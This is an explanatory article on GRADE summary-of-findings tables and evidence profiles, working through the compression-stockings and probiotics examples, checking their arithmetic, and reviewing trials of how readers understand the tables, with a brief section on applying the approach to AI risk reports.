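# Summary-of-findings tables and evidence profiles for AI risk assessments

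## What GRADE tables are and what they contain

GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a system that medical researchers use to rate how far they can trust a body of evidence, and to grade the advice that doctors and health authorities draw from it. The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with the many competing grading scales in health care. According to the group's *What is GRADE?*, more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries endorse or use the system. They include the World Health Organization and Cochrane, an international network whose members write systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question and assess it as a whole.

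Users of GRADE report their results in two standard tables. The shorter one, the summary-of-findings table, has a row for each outcome, such as death or hearing loss, with the size of the effect, a rating of certainty and brief notes. The evidence profile covers the same outcomes in more detail and records each judgement behind each rating. Both tables are hard to understand without knowing the decisions that researchers make before filling them in, so this section describes those decisions first.

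### Fixing the question and the outcomes

*GRADE guidelines* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) starts with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and a set of outcomes. In its example, the population is children with acute otitis media (an infection of the middle ear), the intervention is an antibiotic and the comparison is a placebo. The outcomes are pain after one day, pain between the second and seventh day, hearing at one month and at three months, and side effects (vomiting, diarrhoea or rash). A GRADE question always compares one course of action with another, even if the other is doing nothing, so the effect in each row is the difference between what happens with and without the intervention.

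Reviewers also decide which outcomes deserve a row while they write the protocol, the plan that precedes the review. In *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) describe how reviewers sort outcomes, including harms as well as benefits, into critical, important and not important for the decision. The list starts from what patients and other decision makers care about, so it often includes outcomes that nobody measured. Randomized trials tend to report the intended effect and common, minor side effects, and may leave out a rare harm such as suicide attempts.

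People who want one rating for a whole body of evidence usually take the lowest rating among the critical outcomes, as BMJ Best Practice explains in *What is GRADE?*. A panel could therefore raise the overall rating without any new studies by moving one poorly studied harm from "critical" to "important".

### What a certainty rating means

Raters judge certainty separately for each outcome. (Older GRADE documents call certainty "quality of evidence".) The GRADE Working Group defines it as the certainty that a true effect, association or measure of accuracy lies "on one side of a particular threshold, or in a particular range". This wording dates from *The GRADE Working Group clarifies the construct of certainty of evidence* (Hultcrantz, Rind and colleagues, 2017). Until then, raters judged their certainty in the point estimate, the single best figure from the studies.

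Because a rating now applies to a specific claim, the same trial results can receive different ratings for different claims. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of corticosteroids for patients with pneumonia. Trials yielded a best estimate of 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (the range in which the true effect plausibly lies) from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If the claim is that the drugs prevent some deaths, the whole interval is on the side of benefit, and raters have no reason to lower their certainty because of its width. If only a reduction of at least 10 deaths per 1,000 counts as important, the interval crosses that threshold, and raters lower their certainty. With a threshold of 5 deaths, they would not lower it, because the whole interval is above the threshold.

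GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The levels are ranked but have no percentages attached. Reviewers often convey them through wording. In a Cochrane table on probiotics for children who take antibiotics, "probably decreases" diarrhoea marks a result with moderate certainty, and "may decrease" marks one with low certainty.

The starting level depends on the design of the studies. Evidence from randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives the intervention, starts at high. Evidence from non-randomized studies starts at low, since the people who received the intervention may have differed from the others in ways that also affect the outcome. Some raters assess non-randomized studies with a newer tool called ROBINS-I and start those at high too, but Schünemann and colleagues expect them to subtract two levels for the lack of randomization in nearly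 every case, which brings the rating down to low. Case reports and other unsystematic observations usually end at very low.

From the starting level, raters look for five reasons to go down:

- Risk of bias means that flaws in the design or conduct of the studies probably distorted the result, as when patients in a pain trial know whether they received the drug.
- Inconsistency means that the studies disagree and nobody can explain why, as when one trial finds a large benefit and another finds none in similar patients on similar doses.
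- Indirectness means that the studies examined different people, interventions, comparisons or outcomes from those in the question, as when researchers measure bone density and the patient wants to know about fractures.
- Imprecision means that the studies had too few participants or events to pin the effect down, as when the confidence interval includes both a worthwhile fall in deaths and a worrying rise.
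- Publication bias means that unwelcome results probably never appeared, a suspicion that hangs over 14 trials of flavonoids for haemorrhoids, with only 1,432 patients between them, heavy sponsor involvement and apparently large benefits.

A serious problem under any of these headings lowers the rating by one level and a very serious problem lowers it by two, down to a minimum of very low. Raters can also raise the rating, mostly for non-randomized evidence, when the effect is large, when a bigger dose brings a bigger effect, or when the likely biases would have worked against the finding. Bicycle helmets are the standard example. Observational studies put the odds of head injury with a helmet at 0.31 times the odds without one, and Schünemann and colleagues suggest moderate certainty for an effect that large. They allow high certainty even without a control group for colon perforation after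 colonoscopy, because spontaneous perforation is so rare that a large, representative series of patients can show how often the procedure causes it.

Raters can assign different levels of certainty to two outcomes from the same trials. If doctors and patients know who received the treatment, that knowledge can influence a diagnosis of stroke but can hardly affect a count of deaths, so raters may lower the certainty rating for stroke and leave the rating for deaths unchanged.

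Applying these rules takes judgement. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page includes a question from a reviewer who feared that the rules rated a single small trial with a handful of events too highly. According to the reply, a single study should be rated like any other body of evidence, and a rating that clashes with the raters' considered view is a sign that they have applied the rules wrongly. The reply suggests rating the trial down two levels for imprecision, and perhaps more if the reviewer suspects that other trials went unpublished. A sceptic could call this circular, since the raters' prior opinion is used to check the procedure that was supposed to constrain it. Guyatt and colleagues offered a modest defence in 2011, which was that reasonable people will disagree on close calls, but GRADE lets a reader find the exact judgement on which they disagree. That defence works only if the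 judgements are written down, as they are in the longer table.

### The two tables side by side

The ear-infection question has a table in both formats. The comparison below uses the row for pain at two to seven days to show where each piece of information appears.

| Content | Evidence profile | Summary-of-findings table |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Pain at 2 to 7 days | Pain at 2 to 7 days |
| Studies and design | 10 randomized trials | 10 studies; no column for design |
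| Risk of bias | No serious limitations | No column |
| Inconsistency | No serious inconsistency | No column |
| Indirectness | No serious indirectness | No column |
| Imprecision | No serious imprecision | No column |
| Publication bias | Undetected | No column |
| Participants | Pain in 303 of 1,366 on placebo and 228 of 1,425 on antibiotics | 2,791 in total |
| Relative effect (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.62 to 0.83) |
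| Baseline risk | 257 per 1,000 | 257 per 1,000 |
| Risk with the intervention | No column | 185 per 1,000 (159 to 213) |
| Absolute effect | 72 fewer per 1,000 (44 to 98 fewer) | No column; the reader subtracts |
| Certainty | High | High |
| Comments | No column | Blank in this row |

The risk ratio means that pain was 0.72 times as common with antibiotics as with placebo, and reviewers apply it to the baseline risk to get the figures per 1,000. Cochrane now prefers a summary table that shows the absolute difference, so readers don't have to subtract, and *Core GRADE 6*, the 2025 guide to these tables, adds a plain-language summary of each result. Despite these variations in layout, the main difference between the two formats is still the five columns for the reasons.

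The five columns are more useful in the row for side effects than in a clean row like this one. Antibiotics raised the relative risk of vomiting, diarrhoea or rash fairly consistently across the trials, but the absolute rates of side effects ranged from 1% in one trial to 56% in another. Different antibiotics also have different side effects, and most of the extra cases came from the single trial with the highest risk of bias. The reviewers lowered the certainty rating by one level. Under GRADE, reviewers give the main reason for a downgrade, so they entered inconsistency and recorded the other concerns alongside it. The profile shows "serious" in the inconsistency column, where a reader can see the judgement and dispute it, while the summary table shows only the word "moderate" and a letter that refers to a note.

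The two formats are meant for different readers. Guyatt and colleagues wrote that the profile is for review authors, those who prepare the summary table and anyone who questions a rating, and that guideline panels should use it to check that they agree with the judgements. The summary table is for a broader audience, especially decision-makers. Cochrane puts it at the front of a review, before the background section, and rarely includes the profile.

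Cochrane limits the summary table to seven outcomes for those same readers. The table should hold what is essential for a decision, and Guyatt and colleagues call its format a compromise between simplicity and completeness. Reviewers with more than seven outcomes leave out the less important ones. They rank the outcomes in the protocol, which makes it harder to drop one later because its result is awkward. They may still add an outcome, and Schünemann and colleagues want the table to include any serious harm that comes to light only during the review.

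According to the same chapter, reviewers should keep the critical and important outcomes from the protocol in the table even if they found no data on them. An empty row for long-term hearing loss, for example, shows that the reviewers looked for evidence and found none. Without the row, a reader could not tell whether nobody had studied the outcome or the reviewers had never looked for evidence on it, and might well take the omission for reassurance.

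### Certainty and recommendations

Guideline panels rate certainty and make recommendations in separate steps. Each recommendation has a direction (for or against) and a strength (strong or conditional, which older documents call weak). Systematic reviewers normally produce the tables without making recommendations. *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) treats the separation of certainty ratings from recommendations as the system's defining feature, because earlier scales combined the two judgements.

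Their example is a form of lung cancer that surgeons cannot remove. Several randomized trials compared radiotherapy alone with radiotherapy plus chemotherapy, and the evidence was rated high certainty. The combination added a few months of life on average but also brought the harms and burdens of chemotherapy. Patients will differ on whether that is worth it, so a panel may recommend the combination only weakly even though hardly anyone doubts the numbers. Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are also possible but less common. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) allows them only in special circumstances and generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

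### The question for AI risk

Readers of reports on AI risks also need to know how much confidence to place in each finding, and the findings vary widely. They may concern novices attempting laboratory work with a chatbot's help, the employment of young workers, or a model completing a simulated cyberattack. Some findings are based on comparing people with and without AI, much as a drug trial compares patients with and without a drug. Others have no comparison group, and warnings about loss of control partly concern events that have not happened.

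GRADE's stated limits are a reason for caution in applying it to AI risk. In 2011 Guyatt and colleagues wrote that they had developed it for choices between alternative courses of action, not for questions about risk or prognosis. The GRADE Working Group also discourages modified versions and wants the tables to rest on systematic reviews. But many features of the tables do not depend on the subject being medicine, such as keeping a row for an outcome that nobody has studied or printing the reason for a low rating next to the result.

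## A medical table read row by row

The example summary-of-findings table in Cochrane's handbook covers compression stockings on long flights. Sitting for hours may let a clot form in the deep veins of a passenger's leg, which is called deep vein thrombosis (DVT). If part of the clot breaks away and lodges in the lungs, it causes a pulmonary embolism, which can be fatal. The stockings press gently on the lower leg and help blood flow back to the heart. *Compression stockings for preventing deep vein thrombosis in airline passengers* (Clarke, Broderick and colleagues, 2021) is the latest version of the review on which the table is based.

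The evidence for all seven outcomes comes from randomized trials. The figures below match those Schünemann and colleagues give in the handbook, including a misprint detectable by simple arithmetic.

| Outcome | Risk without stockings | Risk with stockings (95% confidence interval) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Participants (studies) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVT with symptoms | No events | No events | Not estimable | 2,821 (9) | See comment |
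| Symptomless DVT, low-risk travellers | 10 per 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 (0 to 3) | 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | 2,637 (9), both risk groups | High |
| Symptomless DVT, high-risk travellers | 20 per 1,000 | 2 per 1,000 (1 to 8) | Same ratio | Same participants | High |
| Clot in a superficial vein | 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 (2 to 15) | 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13) | 1,804 (8) | Moderate |
| Oedema (swelling), scored 0 to 10 | Mean scores from 6 to 9 | 4.7 points lower (4.5 to 4.9 lower) | None | 1,246 (6) | Low |
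| Pulmonary embolism | No events | No events | Not estimable | 2,821 (9) | See comment |
| Death | No events | No events | Not estimable | 2,821 (9) | See comment |
| Adverse effects | In words only | In words only | Not estimable | 1,182 (4) | See comment |

### One risk ratio, two groups of travellers

A symptomless DVT is a clot that examiners find after the flight although the passenger has noticed nothing. The table has separate rows for low-risk travellers and for high-risk ones, such as people with an earlier DVT, severe obesity or a clotting disorder. Both rows use the same risk ratio, 0.10, and the absolute effect follows from a short formula:

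difference per 1,000 = 1,000 × baseline risk × (risk ratio − 1)

For low-risk travellers this is 1,000 × 0.010 × (0.10 − 1) = −9, or nine fewer clots per 1,000 passengers. Reviewers get the confidence interval by repeating the calculation with each limit of the risk ratio. The lower limit, 0.04, gives 9.6 fewer clots and the upper limit, 0.26, gives 7.4 fewer, so the full result, rounded, is 9 fewer per 1,000 (7 to 10 fewer).

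The numbers in the high-risk row are inconsistent. With a baseline of 20 per 1,000, a ratio of 0.10 gives 2 clots, but its limits give 0.8 and 5.2, which round to an interval of 1 to 5, and the handbook prints 1 to 8. A note under the table gives the high-risk baseline as 30 per 1,000. That baseline produces 3 clots with an interval of 1 to 8, matching Clarke and colleagues, so the 20 and the 2 are misprints. The corrected difference is 27 fewer clots per 1,000 (22 to 29 fewer), three times the figure for low-risk travellers.

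Applying one ratio to both groups assumes that stockings prevent the same share of clots whatever a traveller's starting risk. Schünemann and colleagues cite empirical studies in which relative effects varied less between populations than absolute effects did, and they base the whole format on this pattern. A treatment with a constant risk ratio of 0.75 would lower a risk of 80% to 60% and a risk of 20% to 15%, so a single absolute figure for everyone would mislead both groups. *Health Equity in Systematic Reviews*, a tutorial for reviewers, uses the stockings rows to show how to present populations at different risk. It also describes a review of rotavirus vaccines that went further, with separate tables for countries with low, medium and high child mortality.

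The two versions of the table also label the 0.10 differently. Clarke and colleagues call it an odds ratio, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.25. Odds are the number of people with the outcome divided by the number without it, and for rare outcomes they are almost the same as risks. At a baseline of 30 clots per 1,000 people, an odds ratio of 0.10 leaves 3.1 clots and a risk ratio of 0.10 leaves 3.0. But at a baseline of 50%, the odds ratio would leave a risk of about 9% and the risk ratio 5%, so a wrong label can matter a good deal when the outcome is common.

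A more serious problem is that the baselines should give the risk without stockings, but they must come from averages over everyone in the trials, including the people whom the stockings protected. According to the notes, symptomless clots occurred in 1.45% of participants in the seven trials that excluded high-risk passengers, and in 2.43% in the two trials that recruited them. Clarke and colleagues rounded these figures to 10 and 30 per 1,000, although 24.3 is closer to 20. The risk without stockings was higher than either percentage, at about 36 per 1,000, because 47 of the 50 people with a symptomless clot were in the roughly half of the 2,637 participants who wore no stockings.

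The baseline risks can be roughly corrected. If half the participants in each group of trials wore stockings, and stockings cut the risk to a tenth, the average risk across all participants is 0.55 times the baseline. Dividing 14.5 and 24.3 by 0.55 gives baselines of about 26 and 44 per 1,000.

| Travellers | Baseline per 1,000 | With stockings per 1,000 | Difference per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
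| Low risk, as in the table | 10 | 1 (0 to 3) | 9 fewer (7 to 10 fewer) |
| Low risk, repaired baseline | 26 | 3 (1 to 7) | 23 fewer (19 to 25 fewer) |
| High risk, misprint corrected | 30 | 3 (1 to 8) | 27 fewer (22 to 29 fewer) |
| High risk, repaired baseline | 44 | 4 (2 to 11) | 40 fewer (33 to 42 fewer) |

With the corrected baseline, the benefit for low-risk travellers more than doubles and lies far outside the confidence interval calculated from the original baseline. A reader could not have spotted the problem from the risk ratio or the "high" rating. Schünemann and colleagues warn that these intervals ignore any uncertainty about the baseline, and suggest the baseline may need its own certainty assessment. AAFP's *Cochrane for Clinicians*, a digest for American family doctors, repeats the percentages, giving 2.4% and 1.5% as the rates at which high-risk and other travellers develop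 symptomless clots. The handbook requires a note on the source of every baseline, and without that note nobody could have found the error from the table.

### Superficial clots, side effects and swelling

The row for superficial veins (those just under the skin) passes the same check. Of about 900 people without stockings, 12 had a clot in these veins, which matches the baseline of 13 per 1,000. Multiplying 13 by 0.45 gives 6, which is 7 fewer clots per 1,000. The interval runs from 11 fewer to 2 more. Because a small increase remains possible, the reviewers rated the certainty moderate.

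The row for adverse effects gives information that the average risk ratio of 0.45 does not show. This narrative row has words where the others have numbers, and it reports that passengers in four trials tolerated the stockings very well and made no complaints. A note adds that in another trial four people developed superficial clots in varicose veins near the knee, where the upper edge of the stocking pressed on them. Only four stocking wearers in the eight pooled trials had superficial clots, so these must be the same four people. Stockings may well prevent such clots in most travellers and cause a few in people with varicose veins at the knee.

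Oedema is a continuous outcome, so each passenger has a score rather than an event, and the effect is a difference between average scores. Passengers without stockings averaged between 6 and 9 on the ten-point scale across the trials, and those with stockings averaged 4.7 points lower. Readers need the minimal important difference to judge this effect, which Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) define as the smallest difference in an outcome that patients perceive as important. The specimen gives none for oedema, but this matters little here because the whole interval, 4.5 to 4.9, would show an important benefit even with a demanding threshold of 3 points.

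The confidence interval matters more for small effects. The handbook's second example, the probiotics table, reports that diarrhoea lasted 0.6 days less with probiotics, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.18 days less. Since the interval excludes zero, the result is statistically significant by the conventional test. But the low end, 0.02 days, is only about half an hour. The reviewers judged that no patient would care about a gain that small, so they lowered the certainty for imprecision.

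The swelling row has both the narrowest interval in the stockings table, relative to its effect, and the lowest rating. A narrow interval means only that chance is an unlikely explanation for the result. Nobody had validated the swelling scale, and the people scoring the legs knew who had worn stockings. Enrolling more passengers would not have fixed either problem. Clarke and colleagues add that the same investigators ran all six trials, which the handbook's version omits. Three further trials also found less swelling, but the reviewers could not pool them because they measured it differently, for example by the girth of the calf or ankle.

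### Rows for deaths that did not happen

None of the 2,821 participants died, had a pulmonary embolism or developed a DVT with symptoms. A risk ratio divides one frequency by another, and zero divided by zero is undefined, so the relative effect in these rows is "not estimable". A reader can learn from these rows that the reviewers considered the outcomes important enough to list and that the trials recorded no cases, but not whether stockings affect them.

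The trials were far too small to show whether stockings prevent clots with symptoms. According to AAFP, about 27 in a million passengers have such a clot, in the leg or the lungs, within 14 days of long-distance travel. At that rate, the expected number of cases among 2,821 passengers is 0.08. A trial of this size would almost certainly record none whether the stockings worked perfectly or not at all, and researchers would need about 37,000 passengers to expect one case. The trials in the review also followed people for no more than 48 hours after landing, which leaves out most of those 14 days.

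If none of *n* people has an event, the upper 95% limit for the risk is about 3 divided by *n*, by a statistical rule of thumb. Zero events among 2,821 people therefore can't rule out a risk of roughly 1 per 1,000, which is about 40 times the rate among ordinary travellers.

The certainty cell is hard to fill in these rows, which have no events. A note in the handbook allows a rating of "high" if the trials assessed the outcome properly and the event really did not occur. Clarke and colleagues print the same note, yet conclude that they cannot assess the effect of stockings on death or embolism. Both positions make sense once each has a threshold, in line with GRADE's definition of certainty. With about 1,400 people in each group and no deaths, the two groups' risks are unlikely to differ by more than about 2 per 1,000. A reader who cares only about differences of 5 per 1,000 or more can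 be quite sure that there isn't one, but learns nothing about whether stockings halve the number of fatal embolisms. The specimen gives neither a rating nor a threshold for these rows, and it should give both, because "high" alone would invite the wrong reading.

Filling the gap from the row above would use one outcome as a stand-in for another, which GRADE calls indirectness. Stockings may prevent some deaths, since they prevent symptomless clots and some clots travel to the lungs, but AAFP calls symptomless DVT a finding of uncertain clinical significance. The table gives high-certainty evidence about symptomless clots but no estimate for clots that could kill passengers.

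### Writing an explanation

Much of the checking above depended on the notes, which GRADE calls explanations. In 2016 a Cochrane project produced guidance on how to write them. Santesso's *Guidance for better SoF Table explanations and judgments* lists the qualities of a useful explanation and sets acceptable examples beside poor ones. Schünemann and colleagues, who adapted the guidance for the handbook, want explanations to be short and accurate, and to inform the reader about the judgement in the cell.

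For risk of bias, reviewers should state how many studies had a problem and what it was, for instance that the allocation of patients was not concealed. For inconsistency, they should name the measure they used. For imprecision, they should state the threshold that the confidence interval crosses, if they know it. They should not give a small number of studies as the reason, because one large trial can be precise. They should also avoid calling a result statistically significant or non-significant. Clarke and colleagues do this in their row for adverse effects, where a comment describes the difference in superficial clots as "non-statistically significant".

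The handbook's note on swelling, for example, attributes the low rating to an unvalidated measurement (indirectness) and a lack of blinding (risk of bias). A reader who thinks blinding hardly matters for swelling can see which part of the rating to dispute.

The note attached to the word "stockings" is a poor one. It starts usefully with the compression strengths in the trials, but then covers sizes, the risk of a tight fit, fabric thickness, availability, cost, and advice to wear the stockings around the house before travelling. These later details might help a passenger, but they don't explain any rating or number.

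The guidance also recommends an explanation where reviewers did not lower the rating but others might question that choice. The row for symptomless DVT could use one, because it rests on 50 events and the handbook mentions 400 as a rule of thumb for enough information. The reviewers could reasonably answer that an interval from 0.04 to 0.26 is far from "no effect", but neither version of the table includes that explanation.

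### Verbs for each level of certainty

Many readers will remember a sentence from the abstract rather than a row of figures. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2020) therefore gives a standard wording for each combination of certainty and size of effect. Here are the main versions for an intervention that reduces an outcome.

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small but important effect | Trivial or no effect |
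|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | results in a large reduction | reduces | reduces slightly | results in little to no difference |
| Moderate | probably results in a large reduction | probably reduces | probably reduces slightly | probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | may result in a large reduction | may reduce | may reduce slightly | may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain | the evidence is very uncertain |

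Authors may replace "probably" with "likely", and "may" with "the evidence suggests". The list came from three workshops and a survey with 110 respondents, but the analysis included only the 91 from outside the project. Of the 85 who answered the question, 84 agreed that a conclusion should reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty. They were less happy with the words for low certainty. Half rejected "appears", which some thought sounded supernatural, and Santesso and colleagues dropped it. They kept "suggests", although 57% rejected it and the project had planned to revise any wording that more than 40% found unacceptable. Most respondents were methodologists, and only 13% described themselves as readers of reviews, so the survey is better evidence of what authors will agree to write than of what the public will understand.

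By these rules, stockings "result in a large reduction" in symptomless DVT, "probably reduce" superficial clots and "may result in a large reduction" in swelling. Clarke and colleagues' abstract nearly reverses the last two. It says moderate-certainty evidence shows that superficial clots "may be reduced", and low-certainty evidence shows that swelling "is reduced". Each sentence names its level of certainty, but a reader who goes by the verb alone will trust the less certain finding more.

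Choosing the column takes as much judgement as choosing the row, and several respondents worried about it. In one of the survey's examples, an intervention led to 2 more hip fractures per 1,000 people, and the review treated the increase as too small to matter. A fall of 9 symptomless clots per 1,000 is large as a share of the clots, at 90%, but the benefit could be considered slight because the passengers would have felt nothing. Reviewers have to settle on an absolute threshold before the wording means anything.

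### What the 2025 guidance keeps and changes

*Core GRADE 6* keeps the basic design of the 2013 guidance from Guyatt and colleagues. Each outcome has a relative effect, an absolute effect and a certainty rating, and groups whose baseline risks differ widely have separate rows.

It is stricter about the baseline, which reviewers should take from studies that represent the people the table is for. This may rule out the trials' own comparison groups if the volunteers were unusual. For the stockings table, reviewers would look for a study of ordinary long-haul passengers.

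HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE* (2025), a forum post that reprints the article's summary points, includes the advice that subgroups may have their own rows when there is credible evidence that the intervention works differently in them. The probiotics specimen has separate rows for children under five, whose risk ratio for diarrhoea is 0.41, and older children, whose ratio is 0.81. Low-risk and high-risk travellers, by contrast, share a single ratio and differ only in their baseline risk. Claiming that the ratio differs between groups is stronger than claiming that only the baseline risk does, so a reviewer who splits a row by ratio needs evidence that the difference isn't due to chance.

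For continuous outcomes, *Core GRADE 6* says to report the units and the minimal important difference. Where trials measured the same outcome with different instruments, reviewers can convert the results to the units of one preferred instrument. That might have allowed reviewers to include some of the three unpooled swelling trials in the stockings table, if they could justify converting ankle measurements in centimetres to points on an unvalidated scale.

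The sample table on probiotics already had the plain-language summaries that *Core GRADE 6* calls for, but in the one on stockings, the comments beside all three numerical results were blank. When the summary and the rating are in the same row, a reviewer who writes "may" next to "moderate" is more likely to notice that they don't match.

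## What trials found about people who read the tables

The people who designed the format also used the stockings table in their tests. For *User testing and stakeholder feedback* (2010), Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues consulted an advisory group of more than 50 people by email and watched 21 health professionals and researchers in Norway and the UK think aloud as they read draft tables. The advisers worried about the precision of the data and about whether editors could produce the tables. The readers often couldn't tell what a number referred to, which the designers had not expected. The team spent most of its effort balancing precision and simplicity, and left some problems unsolved, such as how to present continuous outcomes like the swelling scores.

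### Nine fewer per 1,000

An early version of the table gave the effect of stockings as "9 fewer per 1,000". Readers had to subtract 9 from the baseline of 10 to get the risk with stockings, 1 per 1,000. Readers in the user tests hesitated over "9 fewer" or misunderstood it, and so did a larger group soon afterwards.

That group took part in the first of two randomized trials that Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman (2010) report in *Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval*. It took place at a workshop for newcomers to evidence-based practice. About 90 people were in the room and 72 returned the questionnaire. Most were health professionals, and many did not have English as their first language. By chance, 25 of them had received a Cochrane review without a table and 47 had received the same review with a table after the abstract. (The table came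 in a plain and a fully formatted version, but the answers hardly differed, so the researchers merged the two groups.)

The workshop trial measured satisfaction. Of the participants who had the table, 68% agreed that it was easy to find the results for important outcomes, compared with 40% of those without it. Ratings for access to information about the quality of the evidence also clearly favoured the table. The other ratings favoured it too, but those differences could easily be due to chance. Of all participants, 81% wanted Cochrane reviews to include such tables, and 65% approved of the proposed format.

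Then the researchers asked people in the room to work out the risk with stockings. Many gave the wrong answer, though most of them had just said that the results were accessible. Rosenbaum and colleagues concluded that measuring satisfaction without checking understanding can mislead, and they cited a review of graph designs in which people made poor decisions with some of the designs they preferred. The team replaced the column of differences with one that gave the risk with stockings directly, and designed a second trial to test readers' understanding.

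### A review with the table and without it

The second trial involved all 33 people at a meeting of staff from Cochrane's groups in continental Europe. They worked in editorial, administrative, technical or marketing jobs, and only six had a background as health professionals. According to the text of the article, 15 of them had the table and 18 did not. The published abstract has these numbers reversed, which can't be right because the 44% reported for the group without the table is 8 people out of 18 and can't be a whole number of people out of 15.

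The article mostly covers the questions about risk. The results for all four questions appear in a systematic review of research on such summaries, *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats for clinical guideline development groups* (Sharp, Awang Baki and colleagues, 2022).

| Question | Correct without table | Correct with table | Minutes without table | Minutes with table |
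|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without stockings | 44% | 93% | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Risk with stockings | 11% | 87% | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| How confident the review's authors were | 67% | 87% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Which outcomes were important | 33% | 53% | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The gains on the two risk questions are far too large to be due to chance. The table group was also 20 percentage points ahead on the other two questions, but with 33 people the trial was too small to distinguish a gain of that size from no gain. The only clear time saving was the drop from 4 minutes to 1.5. That saving may matter in practice, because family doctors in a study cited by Rosenbaum and colleagues spent less than two minutes on average looking for the answer to a clinical question.

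The researchers had calculated that they needed 58 people per group, but they stopped at 33 in total, partly because they lacked time and money and partly because the effect was already so large. Stopping a trial early because of a large effect tends to exaggerate that effect. However, on the question about the risk with stockings, the confidence intervals for the share of people answering correctly put it at no more than 26% without the table and at least 69% with it, so a cautious reader can expect a gain of around 40 points.

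The choice of comparison limits the result more than the sample size does. People without the table had to search a full review for two numbers, so the trial doesn't show whether a good paragraph containing the same numbers would have worked as well. "Correct" also meant only that the answer matched the review, so a reader who gave the baseline as 10 clots per 1,000 was presumably marked correct, even though that figure is too low.

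### The 2016 redesign

After 2010 the standard table gave the risk with and without the intervention, so readers had to subtract to find the difference. Review authors and editors asked for the difference to be restored. Vandvik and others had already tested changes to the evidence profile in a 2012 trial with members of guideline panels. The changes raised comprehension of key findings by 5% to 47%, and the panellists preferred seeing differences in risk and having notes inside the table instead of below it.

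Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues (2016), in *Improving GRADE evidence tables part 1*, then tested a new summary table against the standard one. Both versions reported the same results, on probiotics for children who take antibiotics. The new version differed in eight ways:

- The numbers of participants and studies moved from their own column into the outcome column.
- The main reason for a low rating appeared beside the rating, for example "low due to imprecision".
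- The notes had the heading "Explanations" instead of "Footnotes".
- Risks appeared as percentages instead of cases per 1,000.
- A new column gave the difference in risk, or the difference between averages.
- The comments column disappeared.
- A new column called "what happens" summed up the effect and its certainty in a short sentence.
- The definitions of the four certainty levels below the table disappeared.

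The researchers sent more than 1,000 invitations and randomized 290 clinicians, guideline developers and researchers. About half had a master's degree or doctorate in research methods or epidemiology, and only 11 said they were not familiar with GRADE at all. Each person saw one of the tables online and answered seven multiple-choice questions with five options each. The main aim was to show that the new table was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on any question.

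| Question | New table | Old table | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do adverse events have a low rating? | 89% | 82% | 7 (−2 to 15) |
| Will fewer children under five have diarrhoea with probiotics? | 96% | 96% | 0 (−5 to 5) |
| How many fewer children under five will have diarrhoea? | 98% | 35% | 63 (55 to 71) |
| Which statement best represents the results for adverse events? | 88% | 26% | 62 (52 to 71) |
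| Which result for children under five is most certain? | 97% | 90% | 7 (0 to 12) |
| How many participants and studies inform the result for adverse events? | 95% | 98% | −3 (−8 to 2) |
| How many fewer or more children over five will have diarrhoea? | 94% | 88% | 6 (0 to 13) |

The new table passed the test on every question. Its two big gains were on questions whose answers are printed in the table. The difference column shows that 13.4% fewer young children have diarrhoea, and the "what happens" column shows that there may be little or no difference in adverse events. With the old table, readers had to subtract 89 per 1,000 from 223 per 1,000 to answer the diarrhoea question. For adverse events, they had to describe in their own words a rise from 18 to 23 per 1,000 with low certainty, and the comment in that row only listed the side effects.

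The 63-point gain probably overstates the effect of the difference column. Readers of the old table also had to subtract for older children, and 88% answered that question correctly, compared with 35% for younger children. Taking 90 from 112 is only a little easier than taking 89 from 223, so the wording of the questions or their answer options probably made one harder than the other.

The trial is consistent with the 2010 work, even though the designers then removed the difference because readers misunderstood it. When the 2010 table gave the difference, readers struggled to work out the risk with stockings. Many readers of the old table in the 2016 trial failed to work out the difference, because the table gave only the risk with probiotics. Readers mostly find the figure that is printed and make mistakes with the one they have to calculate. The new 2016 table avoids the problem by printing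 both, which requires an extra column.

The 2016 trial supports some of the eight changes better than others. Carrasco-Labra and colleagues suggest that percentages may be preferable to cases per 1,000. A large American trial by Woloshin and Schwartz reached the same conclusion, but an earlier systematic review found the opposite. The 2016 trial tested percentages together with the seven other changes, so their own effect is unknown. The new table left out the definitions of the certainty levels, and 72% of readers wanted them back. For each of the new columns, 88% of readers were in favour. Overall, readers rated the new table slightly more accessible (4.1 against 3.7 out of 5).

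The trial had other weaknesses. Participants answered at home without supervision, and most of the researchers belonged to the organisations whose table they were testing. The survey platform was supposed to split people evenly, but it gave 122 people the new table and 168 the old one. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven in fewer than 1 in 100 trials. These weaknesses are unlikely to explain gaps of 60 points, but they are a reason to give little weight to gaps of 6 or 7.

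### Three formats in 2023

*Improving grading of recommendations assessment, development, and evaluation evidence tables part 4* (Morgan, Yepes-Nuñez and colleagues, 2023) compared the standard GRADE table, an alternative GRADE table and a table adapted from the Evidence-based Practice Center program, which produces reviews for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The study recruited researchers, guideline developers, health care providers, policymakers and people from organisations that pass research on to its users.

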